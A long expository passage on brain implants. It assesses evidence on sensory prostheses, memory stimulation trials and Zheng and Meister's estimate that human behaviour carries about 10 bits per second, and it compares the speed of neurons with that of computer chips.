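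Neuralink's visual implant, Blindsight, has not yet undergone that test. A camera would send images to an implant in the visual cortex. According to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea (2026), Elon Musk has said that early users would see something like the graphics of an old Atari game and that later versions might detect infrared, ultraviolet or even radar. In March 2025 he forecast a first human implant by the end of that year. Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* points out that this did not happen and that the company has published results only in monkeys. Neuralink engineer Joseph O'Doherty told a conference in June 2025 that, about two thirds of the time, a monkey with the implant had looked towards the place where a phosphene should appear.

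On 3 December 2026 Musk wrote that the first Blindsight implant was coming "soon", according to *Elon Musk anunță că implantul cerebral Neuralink este aproape de lansare* (2026). The FDA has named Blindsight a "breakthrough device". IBTimes UK's *'Superhuman Capabilities'* explains that this gives the company a faster review but does not establish that the implant is safe or effective. No person has yet received the implant, and vision beyond the human range is planned only for later versions.

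### Artificial touch

Touch implants have gone further, with a measured practical benefit. A person who controls a robotic arm through an implant normally has to watch the hand to know whether it has gripped anything. *A brain-computer interface that evokes tactile sensations improves robotic arm control* (Flesher et al., 2021) describes a man paralysed by a spinal cord injury who controlled a robotic arm through electrodes in his motor cortex. Other electrodes stimulated the part of his cortex that receives touch from the hand, so when sensors in the robotic fingers registered pressure, he felt it as if on his own hand. With this feedback, his median time to pick up and move an object fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2.

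Single electrodes produce crude sensations, such as a tap or a tingle. In *Tactile edges and motion via patterned microstimulation of the human somatosensory cortex*, Valle and colleagues (2025) stimulated groups of electrodes in planned sequences, and participants could feel the direction of an edge or something moving across the skin. This worked because the researchers knew which patch of skin each electrode corresponded to. They could ask participants where they felt each one and get an immediate answer. Researchers trying to write an abstract idea into the brain would have no such simple way to check each electrode.

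### Steady stimulation and memory

Researchers have tried harder to improve memory with implants than any other mental faculty. Most of this work concerns episodic memory, the memory of particular events, which people use to recall where they parked this morning. The hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each side of the brain, is essential for forming such memories. Much of its input arrives through the neighbouring entorhinal cortex.

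Suthana and colleagues (2012) studied seven people with epilepsy as they learned locations in a virtual town. They reported in *Memory enhancement and deep-brain stimulation of the entorhinal area* that stimulating the entorhinal cortex during learning improved the participants' memory by 64 per cent.

Jacobs, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Direct Electrical Stimulation of the Human Entorhinal Region and Hippocampus Impairs Memory*, tried to repeat this with 49 patients and got the opposite result. In one task, patients steered through a virtual space to an object, then returned to its location from memory after it had disappeared. In another, they studied lists of words. On some trials they received 50 pulses a second for about five seconds while learning, and on others none. No patient improved significantly with stimulation. Stimulating the entorhinal cortex reduced accuracy by an average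 of 9 per cent, and stimulating the hippocampus reduced it by 8 per cent, according to Neuroscience News' *Deep Brain Stimulation May Not Boost Memory*.

The later experiment deserves more weight because it had seven times as many patients and eight times as many memory tests per session. In the earlier study, the objects also stayed visible during the test, so a patient could have found one by luck. The review *Neuroprosthetics* suggests a different explanation, that the two teams probably stimulated slightly different spots.

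The exact site and kind of current seem to matter. Titiz, Hill and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst microstimulation in the human entorhinal area improves memory specificity*, used much finer electrodes and short bursts of weak current in 13 patients, who then got better at recognising people they had seen. Jun, Kim and Chung (2019), in *Direct Stimulation of Human Hippocampus During Verbal Associative Encoding Enhances Subsequent Memory Recollection*, found that stimulating the hippocampus helped patients remember pairs of words. Stimulating a single site can also help with one kind of material and not another, as Wahlstrom, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found in *Direct electrical stimulation of the human amygdala enhances recognition memory for objects but not scenes*. These findings make it hard to claim that stimulation always harms memory, but nobody can yet predict reliably which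 site and current will help a given patient.

### Stimulation timed by a decoder

People's ability to take in new information varies from moment to moment, so an electrical current that interrupts a lapse might also disrupt memory when it is working well. Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, therefore used a decoder to decide when to stimulate. Their 25 patients saw lists of 12 nouns, did arithmetic to keep them from rehearsing the words, and then recalled as many as they could.

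In at least three sessions without stimulation, the team recorded the strength of brain activity at a range of frequencies on every electrode. They then fitted, for each patient, the equation

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where x is the list of measured strengths, p is the estimated probability that the patient will later recall the word, and w and b are constants chosen to match what the patient had in fact recalled. In later sessions the system calculated p for each new word. If it fell below 0.5, the system stimulated for half a second. On the comparison lists it calculated p but never stimulated, so the team could compare stimulated words with unstimulated ones that the decoder had rated equally poorly.

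The decoder was only modestly accurate. Given a word that a patient later remembered and one that the patient forgot, it assigned the remembered word a higher probability of recall about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Even so, patients were 15 per cent more likely to recall a word if the system had stimulated the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, while they studied it. Stimulating other areas did not help.

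The 15 per cent is a relative increase, and these patients had recalled only about 26 per cent of words in the earlier sessions, or three words out of 12. A 15 per cent increase would add about half a word per list if it applied to every word, but the system stimulated only about half of them. The statistical evidence was also weak, with P values of 0.04 and 0.02 depending on the method of analysis.

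A programming error later made it possible to test whether the timing mattered. *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects* (Ezzyat, Kragel and colleagues, 2023) reports on 47 patients, 14 of whom had taken part in the earlier work. For 13 of the 47, the decoder learned nothing useful because its data were mislabelled, so it stimulated at effectively random moments. Those patients did not improve, while the 34 with working decoders did. The benefit was largest when the electrodes were close to white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect distant parts of the brain.

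*Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation on Memory* (Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the same research network, analysed 50 patients. Recall rose by 12.4 per cent with timed stimulation and did not change reliably with random stimulation. In the timed group, patients who recalled less than about 30 per cent of the words without stimulation improved by 21.5 per cent. The others improved by 2.8 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

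People who score badly by chance tend to score better next time, which could make poor performers appear to gain more. But the patients who received random stimulation showed no such pattern, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The simplest interpretation is that timed stimulation repairs lapses, and people with good memories have fewer of them.

### Stimulation modelled on the patient's own hippocampus

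A more ambitious approach is to supply the pattern of activity itself. Within the hippocampus, signals pass from a region called CA3 to one called CA1. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018), Hampson, Song and colleagues recorded neurons in both regions while patients memorised pictures. For each patient, they built a model that predicts CA1's firing from CA3's, and fitted it to trials on which the patient had remembered correctly. On later trials, they delivered the predicted pattern to CA1 as electrical pulses while the patient looked at a new picture.

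Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) describes a memory experiment with eight people who had epilepsy. They saw a picture and, after a short delay, picked it out from four or five. With stimulation, they performed 37 per cent better than baseline. In a longer test, they had to recognise photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier, and they performed 35 per cent better. Random pulses gave results similar to or worse than no stimulation, which suggests that the pattern mattered and not just the presence of current.

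The patient was already looking at the picture, and the pulses strengthened a memory that was forming anyway. No patient gained a memory of a picture they had not seen. The team's press release describes the procedure as writing in the patient's own code for memory, which suggests more than the experiment achieved.

Roeder and colleagues came closer to writing particular content. They recorded brain activity in 14 patients as they looked at pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. For each patient, they extracted a fixed four-second pattern for each category, removing whatever the categories had in common. Patients then saw new pictures while the system stimulated the brain with the matching pattern (such as "animal" for a picture of a horse), a mismatched pattern, or nothing. Between 15 and 75 minutes later, the patients rated how familiar the pictures looked.

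The researchers could test 67 combinations of patient and category. With the matching pattern, memory was significantly better in 9 of them and significantly worse in 5. With a mismatched pattern, it was better in 7 and worse in 9. If the patterns conveyed the idea of an animal or a tool, the matching ones should have helped memory clearly more than the mismatched ones, but chance could easily produce a difference this small. The researchers acknowledge that the patterns were less specific to their categories than they had intended.

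Each combination also had only six or seven stimulated trials with the matching pattern. The researchers estimated their statistical power at about 10 per cent, so the experiment would miss a real effect about nine times out of ten. Sixty-seven tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce about three significant results by chance. The experiment produced fourteen, well above that number, so the stimulation probably had some effect, but any single result is doubtful.

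Almost all the improvements occurred in people with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. Five of those six patients improved in at least one category, compared with none of the four patients with intact memory who received stimulation on both sides.

| Study | Patients | Stimulation | Memory compared with no stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suthana and colleagues | 7 | Steady | 64% better |
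| Hampson and colleagues | 8 | Modelled on own hippocampus | 35–37% better |
| Roeder and colleagues | 14 | Fixed pattern for each category | 3 patients better overall, 4 worse |
| Ezzyat and colleagues, 2018 | 25 | Timed by a decoder | 15% better |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 49 | Steady | 8–9% worse |
| Zhang and colleagues | 50 | Timed by a decoder | 12% better |

The largest gains come from the smallest studies, though the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. A small study can reach statistical significance only if its estimate is large, so the small studies that attract attention tend to overstate the effect. The best current estimate for timed stimulation is a gain of 12 to 15 per cent in people with epilepsy. The larger figure for modelled patterns needs to be replicated in more people. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks for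 next-generation hippocampal memory prosthetics*, a review from August 2026, still describes how widely the result applies as unestablished.

### Who took part, and whether healthy people would benefit

The participants in the main memory trials had epilepsy that drugs could not control. Doctors had already placed electrodes in their brains for days or weeks to find where the seizures began, and the patients agreed to do memory tests during that time. The tests required no extra surgery, but the electrode sites had not been chosen to improve memory. The trials compared each patient's results with and without stimulation, so differences between people could not explain a gain. They did not show whether a gain on a word list in hospital would last for months at home.

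No trial described here implanted electrodes in healthy people to improve their memory. The nearest evidence comes from patients whose memory was good, and it is discouraging. The better performers in Zhang and colleagues' study gained 2.8 per cent, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so the true effect could be anything from a small loss to a gain of about 10 per cent.

Researchers have tested stimulation through the scalp on healthy volunteers. It needs no surgery but reaches the brain weakly and over a wide area. Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015), in *Quantitative Review Finds No Evidence of Cognitive Effects in Healthy Populations*, pooled studies of single sessions with a steady current and found no reliable effect on thinking. By contrast, Grover and colleagues (2022), in *Long-lasting, dissociable improvements in working memory and long-term memory in older adults*, gave people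 over 65 rhythmic stimulation on four days and reported better recall of words a month later. These volunteers were healthy for their age, but a gain that partly offsets ageing is still closer to restoration than to augmentation.

Companies are also trying to restore memory. Among the epilepsy patients who received timed stimulation, recall rose by 19 per cent in those with a history of serious head injury. Nia Therapeutics, a US company, is developing an implant for memory loss after such injuries. *Biomarker-Guided Brain Stimulation for Memory Loss*, a conference abstract from 2025, describes tests of a 64-channel prototype in sheep. The FDA gave Nia's device breakthrough status in March 2026. Law (2026) reports in *Nia Therapeutics plans FIH memory loss implant trial after FDA green light* that the company still had to apply for permission to run its first human trial.

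### Whether a brain can learn new channels

If researchers cannot find the brain's code for an idea, the brain might learn the device's code instead, much as children learn to read without anyone first finding the neurons for each letter. Experiments on animals give some idea of how far and how fast such learning can go.

In *Neural constraints on learning* (2014), Sadtler and colleagues studied monkeys that moved a cursor with signals from roughly 90 sites in the motor cortex. Neurons in the same circuits tend to fire faster or slower together, so only some of the possible patterns of activity normally occur. Suppose two neurons always speed up and slow down together, and the decoder, which turns their signals into movement, sends the cursor right when both are fast and left when both are slow. If the decoder then swaps the two directions, the monkey can learn the new rule using patterns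 it already produces. If the decoder instead requires one neuron to be fast while the other is slow, the monkey has to produce a pattern that its brain does not normally make.

With 90 sites, the same idea needs more dimensions. The team found that about ten underlying factors captured most of the coordinated activity, and then changed the decoder. The monkeys largely mastered the new decoders within a few hours when they could operate them with existing combinations of those factors, but made little progress in the same time when the decoders required new combinations. *Learning by neural reassociation* (Golub and colleagues, 2018) showed that in the fast learning, the monkeys kept the same set of activity patterns and attached them to different movements.

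The brain can go beyond its existing repertoire of activity patterns, but it needs repeated practice with clear feedback on every attempt, such as a moving cursor. In *New neural activity patterns emerge with long-term learning*, Oby and colleagues (2019) let monkeys practise the difficult decoders over many days. New patterns appeared and improved the monkeys' control.

In *Perceiving invisible light through a somatosensory cortical prosthesis* (2013), Thomson, Carra and Nicolelis fixed infrared detectors to the heads of adult rats and connected them to the part of the cortex that receives touch from the whiskers. The detector triggered electrical pulses in the cortex, which became faster as the rat turned to face an infrared source. At first the rats often scratched their faces, as if something were touching them. After about a month they swept their heads from side to side to find the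 source and went to it for a reward. The same neurons still responded to the whiskers, so the new sense did not displace touch.

More detectors made the task easier. *Embedding a panoramic representation of infrared light in the adult rat somatosensory cortex* (Hartmann et al., 2016) reports that rats learned within days when they had four infrared detectors pointing in different directions, each connected to its own site in the cortex. *A learning-based approach to artificial sensory feedback leads to optimal integration* (Dadarlat, O'Doherty and Sabes, 2015) describes monkeys trained on signals with no natural meaning. Pulses on eight electrodes indicated the direction and distance from the hand to a hidden target. After long practice with the pulses and visual cues together, the monkeys could reach the target from the pulses alone. When both were available, they combined the two.

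The infrared rats come closest to augmentation in this section, because they could detect something that no healthy rat can. But they gained only a very simple sense, and a person can get much richer infrared vision from a thermal camera's screen. The experiments suggest that a brain can learn an arbitrary code when the signal is simple and useful for deciding where to move. Nobody has shown that a brain could learn one for abstract ideas, where the feedback would be slow and often ambiguous.

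### Evidence on reasoning

There is much less to report on reasoning. The closest result comes from a trial described by Stanford Medicine (2023), in which five people with lasting damage from moderate to severe brain injuries received deep brain stimulation, a steady current that doctors also use for Parkinson's disease. Surgeons targeted part of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain that helps keep the cortex alert. After about three months, the participants were on average 32 per cent faster at a test of joining numbers and letters in alternating order. One woman could read a novel again and remember how much money was in her bank account.

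The test measures speed and attention more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The trial was also small and had no separate control group, so practice may account for some of the gain. The current probably helped by making an underactive brain more alert, so it may do less for a healthy person, whose brain is already alert.

The evidence is therefore strongest for the senses, where researchers can use the brain's own maps to decide roughly where to stimulate, and the person can report what they feel or see. Memory is harder. Timed stimulation can modestly improve how well some patients learn what they are shown, but it adds no information of its own, and the patients with the best memories gained little or nothing. No published implant trial has shown that stimulation improves a healthy person's reasoning, and nobody has transferred a fact, a concept or a line of argument from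 a computer directly into a human brain.

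## Measurements of how much information people take in and put out

Elon Musk's argument for brain implants assumes that healthy people form thoughts much faster than they can type or say them, so a faster channel would let them express more. "We have a bandwidth problem," he told the podcaster Joe Rogan in 2018, arguing that fingers are too slow for communicating with a computer. The clinical trials cannot test this assumption, because none of their participants reached the speed of ordinary conversation.

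In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, published as a preprint and then in the journal *Neuron*, Zheng and Meister (2024) call the belief behind Musk's remark an illusion. The two neuroscientists, who work at the California Institute of Technology, reviewed measurements from most of the past century and concluded that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second, while the senses gather about a billion. If they are right, Musk could communicate with a computer as quickly by telephone as through a brain implant.

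### How to count the bits in behaviour

Any such count depends on which actions count as different. A typist who presses E instead of R changes the text, but one who holds the key down for 92 milliseconds instead of 91 does not. Zheng and Meister therefore count only the differences that matter to a set task:

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the uncertainty, in bits, about what the person will do in the next second. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the whole context, including the task. If a typist copies a manuscript without errors, anyone holding the manuscript can predict every keystroke, so H(A|C) is zero and all of H(A) counts as information.

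A choice among 26 equally likely letters would be worth 4.7 bits, but the letters of English are far from equally likely. After "q", the next letter is nearly always "u". Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that, once a reader has seen the preceding text, each new character adds only about one bit. An expert typist manages 120 words a minute, so the sum is

120 words × 5 characters × 1 bit / 60 seconds = 10 bits per second

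Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that 10 bits per second means the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second (2¹⁰ is 1,024). Even experts slow down sharply when they have to type random characters, which shows that typists also depend on the predictability of ordinary text, which the calculation discounts.

The same calculation gives about 4.7 bits per second for T15, who averaged 56 words a minute with his speech implant. The rate was 0.5 with his head-controlled mouse, and it is about 13 for a healthy speaker at 160 words a minute. These figures don't account for errors, which would lower T15's rate somewhat. They already exclude most of what his decoder's language model contributes, because the model fills in the predictable parts of sentences, which add almost no bits.

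### Why cursor scores are a different kind of bit

Neuralink reports 8 to 10 bits per second for moving a cursor to squares on a grid. This figure is not comparable with the rate for T15's speech, which is about half as high, or for an expert typist, which is about the same, because the bits are counted differently. In the grid test, the computer picks each target at random, so every square is equally likely and a correct selection counts as a full choice among hundreds. A typed character counts as about one bit, however many keys the keyboard has.

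Under the grid formula, the expert typist's ten keystrokes a second on a 30-key keyboard would score 10 × log₂ 29, or about 49 bits per second. T15 scored 1.67 bits per second on a grid of 36 squares, which is one net selection about every three seconds. If those squares were letters, he would be spelling English at a third of a bit per second. His speech decoder is 14 times faster than that, although the raw scores of 4.7 and 1.67 differ by a factor of less than three.

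Pointing scores also vary with the measurement method. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) reports 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for an ordinary mouse, whereas Neuralink reports 8 to 10 for a mouse.

### Different skills, similar rates

Zheng and Meister did similar sums for a wide range of activities.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
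| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top level | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10–12 |
| Memorising a scrambled Rubik's cube | 12 |
| Listening to a presentation | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising drawings of objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking, measured in 17 languages | 39 |

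Memory contests give some of the cleanest measurements, because the organisers shuffle the material and check every answer. A pack of 52 cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so one order carries about 226 bits. The record holder of 2018 studied a pack for 12.74 seconds and later recalled it perfectly, so he took in about 18 bits per second. In blindfolded cubing, the player memorises a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it blindfolded. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record holder memorised his in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits per second.

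That player spent 5.5 seconds looking and 7.3 seconds solving. Zheng and Meister argue that if the hands were the main limit, solving would take much longer than looking. The times give their argument some support, but the two phases use different skills, and a champion will have trained whichever was slower.

An experiment by the psychologist William Hick in 1952 separates choosing from moving more directly. Participants watched a set of lamps and pressed the key that matched whichever one lit up. The average time for n lamps followed the rule

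time = a + b log₂ n

where a covers the parts of the response that do not depend on the number of options, such as the press itself. As *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (2021) explains, this means that people gain information at a constant rate however many options they face. Later experiments put that rate at about 5 bits per second, so b is about 0.2 seconds per bit. Going from two lamps to eight adds two bits and therefore about 0.4 seconds, although the finger makes much the same movement. The extra time must go on identifying the lamp and choosing the key.

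In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated an even lower limit of 3 to 4 bits per second for the mental processes that select what reaches awareness. They varied how uncertain a visual judgement was and how long people had to look, then calculated the limit from the accuracy of the answers.

The rates in the table span a factor of ten, so "10 bits per second" is a rough centre. Zheng and Meister say that many of their estimates are good only to within a factor of two, which doesn't trouble them because they want to explain a ratio of a hundred million. Small factors matter more to someone designing an implant, since people's output would roughly triple if they could write as fast as they read.

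The high figures are the least certain. The object-recognition figure comes from a 1956 experiment in which people saw 16 drawings for half a second and most could name two. It is calculated as if each name were a choice among 1,000 equally likely nouns. The reading figure counts one bit for every letter the eyes pass over, but speed readers who triple their pace understand less of what they read.

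### Why speech also appears as 39 bits per second

In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) found that speech conveys close to 39 bits per second in each of the languages they studied. They multiplied the average information in a syllable by the number of syllables people say per second. The languages ranged from 5 to 8 bits per syllable, according to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, but people speak more slowly in languages with more information per syllable.

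Coupé and colleagues' figure is three times the 13 bits per second that Zheng and Meister calculate for spoken English. Zheng and Meister point out that the syllable measure leaves out much of the redundancy in language, which Coupé and colleagues acknowledge in their methods section. For example, a listener who hears "once upon a" can easily guess the next word, so the word adds little information. It still counts as several bits under a measure that leaves out most of the sentence.

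A rough calculation suggests that this accounts for about half of the gap. English words average about one and a half syllables, so 160 words a minute is four syllables a second. At 6.5 bits per syllable, the middle of the range, that would be 26 bits per second, twice Zheng and Meister's figure for the same speech. The remaining factor of 1.5 comes from pace. At that density, people have to say six syllables a second to reach 39 bits per second, whereas Zheng and Meister took their 160 words a minute from guidelines for comfortable narration.

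Both numbers are correct, but they measure information differently and should not be compared directly. Comparing T15's 4.7 bits per second with 39 would make him look eight times slower than a healthy speaker. When both are measured the same way, he is about three times slower than someone talking at 160 words a minute.

### A billion bits from the senses

The figure of a billion bits per second comes from the cones, the cells in the eye that respond to light in daytime. A cone's voltage varies over about 100 millivolts, with about 1 millivolt of noise. The signal is therefore 100 times stronger than the noise in voltage and 10,000 times stronger in power. The cone can change its voltage about 20 times a second. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel then gives 20 × log₂ 10,000, or about 270 bits per second for each cone. The total for the 6 million cones in one eye is about 1.6 billion bits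 per second.

Much less information leaves the eye than enters it. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each can fire about 50 times a second when strongly stimulated, and each spike carries about two bits, so the nerve can carry at most about 100 million bits per second. Older estimates were lower. *Searching for the Majority* (2008) repeats a popular figure of 11 million bits per second from the whole body, with the conscious mind handling at most 50 bits per second.

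The estimate of a billion bits per second is also an upper limit. A cone reaches 270 bits per second only if the light on it changes fast and unpredictably, and in a real scene neighbouring cones receive nearly the same light. The true ratio of sensory input to behavioural output is therefore probably well below a hundred million. Even by the lowest of these estimates, people use a tiny fraction of the information their senses deliver.

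The brain may store much of the rest unconsciously. Zheng and Meister discuss kittens whose visual cortex partly rewired itself because they grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens saw angles within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Learning this range perfectly takes log₂(180/40), or about two bits, over an entire upbringing. A large change in wiring can therefore contain very little information. Other kinds of unconscious learning remain possible, although Zheng and Meister know of no convincing proposal for one.

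### The objection from unconscious movement

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, has called the estimate for conscious tasks "airtight". But he says the rate could be much higher if it included unconscious processes such as walking, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). He and Andrew Pruszynski argued in a reply published in 2025 that the brain's unconscious control of the body carries far more than 10 bits per second. Paradromics, an American company that makes brain implants, puts the rate for coordinating the joints at 465 bits per second. The company has a commercial interest in high numbers, but the figure is plausible because a body has many joints and must adjust them continually to stay upright.

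Zheng and Meister's definition deliberately excludes these adjustments. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, defends that choice with the example of turning one face of a Rubik's cube. The turn involves finger positions, grip, touch and dozens of small corrections, but the person decides only which face to turn. Trained movement routines, the spinal cord and the cube's mechanism handle the rest.

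The disagreement is therefore largely about what to count. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's higher number matters for a robotic arm, because either the user's brain or software in the arm has to supply the fine corrections. Musk wants to speed up deliberate communication, so the lower number is more relevant to his claim. The higher number includes signals that people don't send deliberately, such as those that keep their ankles steady.

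### What a faster output channel would gain

Suppose a person forms messages at F bits per second and a channel can express them at up to E. If the two go on at the same time, as when a speaker plans the next phrase during this one, the slower of them sets the output rate:

R = min(F, E)

Behavioural measurements reveal only R. Disease had made E very small for T15, so the implant increased his output about ninefold. His muscles still limited his speed afterwards, as shown by the fact that he was faster when he mouthed words silently than when he tried to say them aloud.

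For a healthy person who talks at 13 bits per second, the gain in speed from a perfect implant depends on F. The implant would make them 15 per cent faster if F is 15 bits per second, and could make them ten times as fast if F is 130.

Hick's lamp experiment, the slowdown on random text, and the similarity of the rates across activities that use very different muscles all suggest that F is not far above R. Reading suggests a larger gap, because people seem to take in language two or three times faster than they produce it. But this does not show that they could compose it that fast, since following an argument is usually easier than making one up.

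Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get past the speed limit on conscious thought. He may be right, but nobody knows what causes the limit, so it is hard to say whether a device could raise it. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person. Zheng and Meister cite a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that reproduces simple decisions. Hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex, yet even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time.

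Extra electrodes would still be useful even if the rate of thought had a low limit. Paradromics compares the problem to a speed camera, which needs a detailed image to read a number plate only a few characters long. Each second, T15's implant takes 7.7 million voltage samples, reduces them to 25,600 numbers, and produces 4.7 bits of English. More electrodes would mainly make those bits more accurate.

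Paradromics (2026) reports that its implant exceeded 200 bits per second, with a delay of 56 milliseconds, on the company's own benchmark. This result measures how much information the hardware can pick up and decode. It does not show that a person could think of 200 bits' worth of things to communicate each second.

Jiang adds that people have to endorse what they express. A decoder may detect a word the user considered and rejected, or one they merely read. The more private mental activity a decoder can detect, the more often the user must confirm what they meant, which takes time. Prediction can recover some of that time. At 10 bits per second, a person can choose among about 1,000 options each second, and those options could be whole paragraphs drafted by a computer. Choosing among paragraphs would get far more done per bit, but it works just as well with a mouse or a voice command.

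### Bostrom's objection to faster input

A mind joined to a computer would also have to take in the computer's output. *SRG 4* summarises Bostrom's doubt that implants can outdo the senses, which applies most directly here. The eye is already a fast input, and much of the cortex interprets what it sends. The slow step comes later, when the person extracts meaning.

By Zheng and Meister's figures, someone who reads at 45 bits per second uses less than a millionth of the optic nerve's capacity, so the nerve does not limit how fast they read. They also calculate that a person who absorbed 10 bits per second, day and night for a hundred years, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. An ordinary home connection can download that much in minutes. An implant could store all of it from the first day, but its owner would still need a century to learn it at that rate.

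The objection is weaker for people who lack a working sense. Zheng and Meister propose that a computer should describe the scene aloud to a blind user, since they estimate that nobody extracts more than about 10 bits per second from what they see. They note that everyone who received a retinal implant remained legally blind. Paradromics answers that a sensory implant should restore experience as well as function. A spoken description can help someone find a door but is a poor substitute for seeing a friend's face, so both positions are reasonable given their different goals.

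### Thoughts that never become words

The best reply to Bostrom and to Zheng and Meister is that an implant might carry content that people never turn into words or movements. An architect may picture a whole building and then spend an hour describing it. If a device could transmit the picture itself, we could infer little about its speed from how fast people talk, and the receiving brain might not have to work out the meaning from sentences.

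This helps only if the picture is as complete as it feels, which Zheng and Meister doubt. They suggest asking the guests at a dinner party to close their eyes and describe the table, which most people find much harder than they expect. They think thoughts are similar. A person could think any of about 1,000 things in the next second, and this feels like having all those thoughts at once.

Their argument shows that a feeling of richness is poor evidence, but the richness could still be real. Every figure in their table measures output through the body, so a faster internal stream would not have appeared there. Jiang, who is sceptical of extreme claims for implants, concedes that the size of any such stream "remains an empirical question".

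Existing implants have not answered this question. The inner speech that Kunz and colleagues decoded already consists of words. Jiang also lists signals that a decoder might read without the user composing anything, such as attention, fatigue and the brain's response to an error. A computer that detected its user's confusion could repeat an explanation. Reading such signals would increase the information leaving the brain, but it would not help the person express more thoughts.

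An experiment could settle the matter by asking people to invent something that is slow to describe. Suppose a computer names ten pieces of furniture, and a participant who has an implant but can speak normally decides where to put each one in an imaginary room of 16 squares. A full arrangement contains up to 40 bits. The decoder reports the arrangement as soon as it can, and the participant then uses a mouse, with no time limit, to show where they had imagined each piece. Researchers would subtract the information that a program could guess from the list of furniture alone. They would time a long series of rooms, from the naming of the furniture to the decoder's report. The same people would also do the task by speaking and by using the mouse as fast as they could.

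If the implant's rate levelled off near the participants' best rate by voice or hand, even after weeks of practice and with more electrodes, the limit would be how fast people can form the arrangement. If it kept rising well beyond that, Musk would be right that the body is the bottleneck. To test input in the same way, researchers would deliver new material to one group through an implant, have another group read it for the same length of time, and then give both groups problems that depend on it. Neither test is possible with existing implants.

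## The physical comparison of neurons and computer chips

Zheng and Meister estimate the rate of deliberate human behaviour at about 10 bits per second, and nobody knows what sets the limit. The slowness of neurons may be part of the reason. The transistors on a chip switch millions of times faster, which is the main physical argument for expecting a digital mind to think faster than a human one. An implant would not speed up its owner's neurons, so the comparison applies mostly to minds that run entirely on hardware.

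### The speed of the components

The mathematician John von Neumann compared brains and computers in *The Computer and the Brain*, a short book published in 1958, the year after his death. Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* traces the tradition of such comparisons to it. *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) summarises his figures: the brain had about 10 billion neurons and a computer about 10,000 switching components, but a neuron took 5 milliseconds to do what a component did in a thousandth of a millisecond.

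When he also allowed neurons time to recover fully between spikes, he estimated that the machine was 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. But neurons took up 100 million to a billion times less space than the components of the 1950s, and used less energy by a similar factor. Dividing one advantage by the other, he concluded that neurons could perform about 10,000 times as many actions per second for the same volume or power. He therefore expected efficient brains to do many things at once and efficient machines to do a few things very fast. He warned against taking the 10,000 figure too literally, because not all serial work can be made parallel.

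Bostrom updated the comparison in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and a modern processor ticks about 2 billion times a second:

2,000,000,000 / 200 = 10,000,000

Signals travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres a second or less, whereas chips can communicate by light at 300 million metres a second, 2.5 million times as fast. Bostrom uses these speeds to work out how large a mind can be. If any two parts of it must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has 5 milliseconds each way, in which a fast nerve fibre carries it 60 centimetres. A sphere 60 centimetres across has a volume of about 0.11 cubic metres, roughly 80 times that of a human brain. An electronic system could meet the same requirement at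 the size of a dwarf planet. Most fibres inside the brain are much slower than 120 metres a second, so a real brain has less room to grow than this calculation suggests.

Bostrom also lists advantages unrelated to speed. Transistors are more reliable than neurons and do not tire. Software can make exact copies of itself as long as there is hardware to run them, while children are born without the knowledge their parents acquired. Copying is perhaps the most certain advantage on his list, because any program can be copied, regardless of how brains compute. It is less certain that digital minds could exchange memories, because they would have to store what they know in the same format.

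### The hundred-step rule

In the 1980s the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard drew a different conclusion from the slowness of neurons. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, explain the reasoning. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs. At 5 milliseconds a step,

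0.5 seconds / 0.005 seconds = 100 steps

The chain of neurons between seeing the picture and naming it can therefore be only about a hundred steps long. The best AI programs of 1987 needed millions of steps for the same tasks and were much less general, so the brain must do an enormous amount of work in each step.

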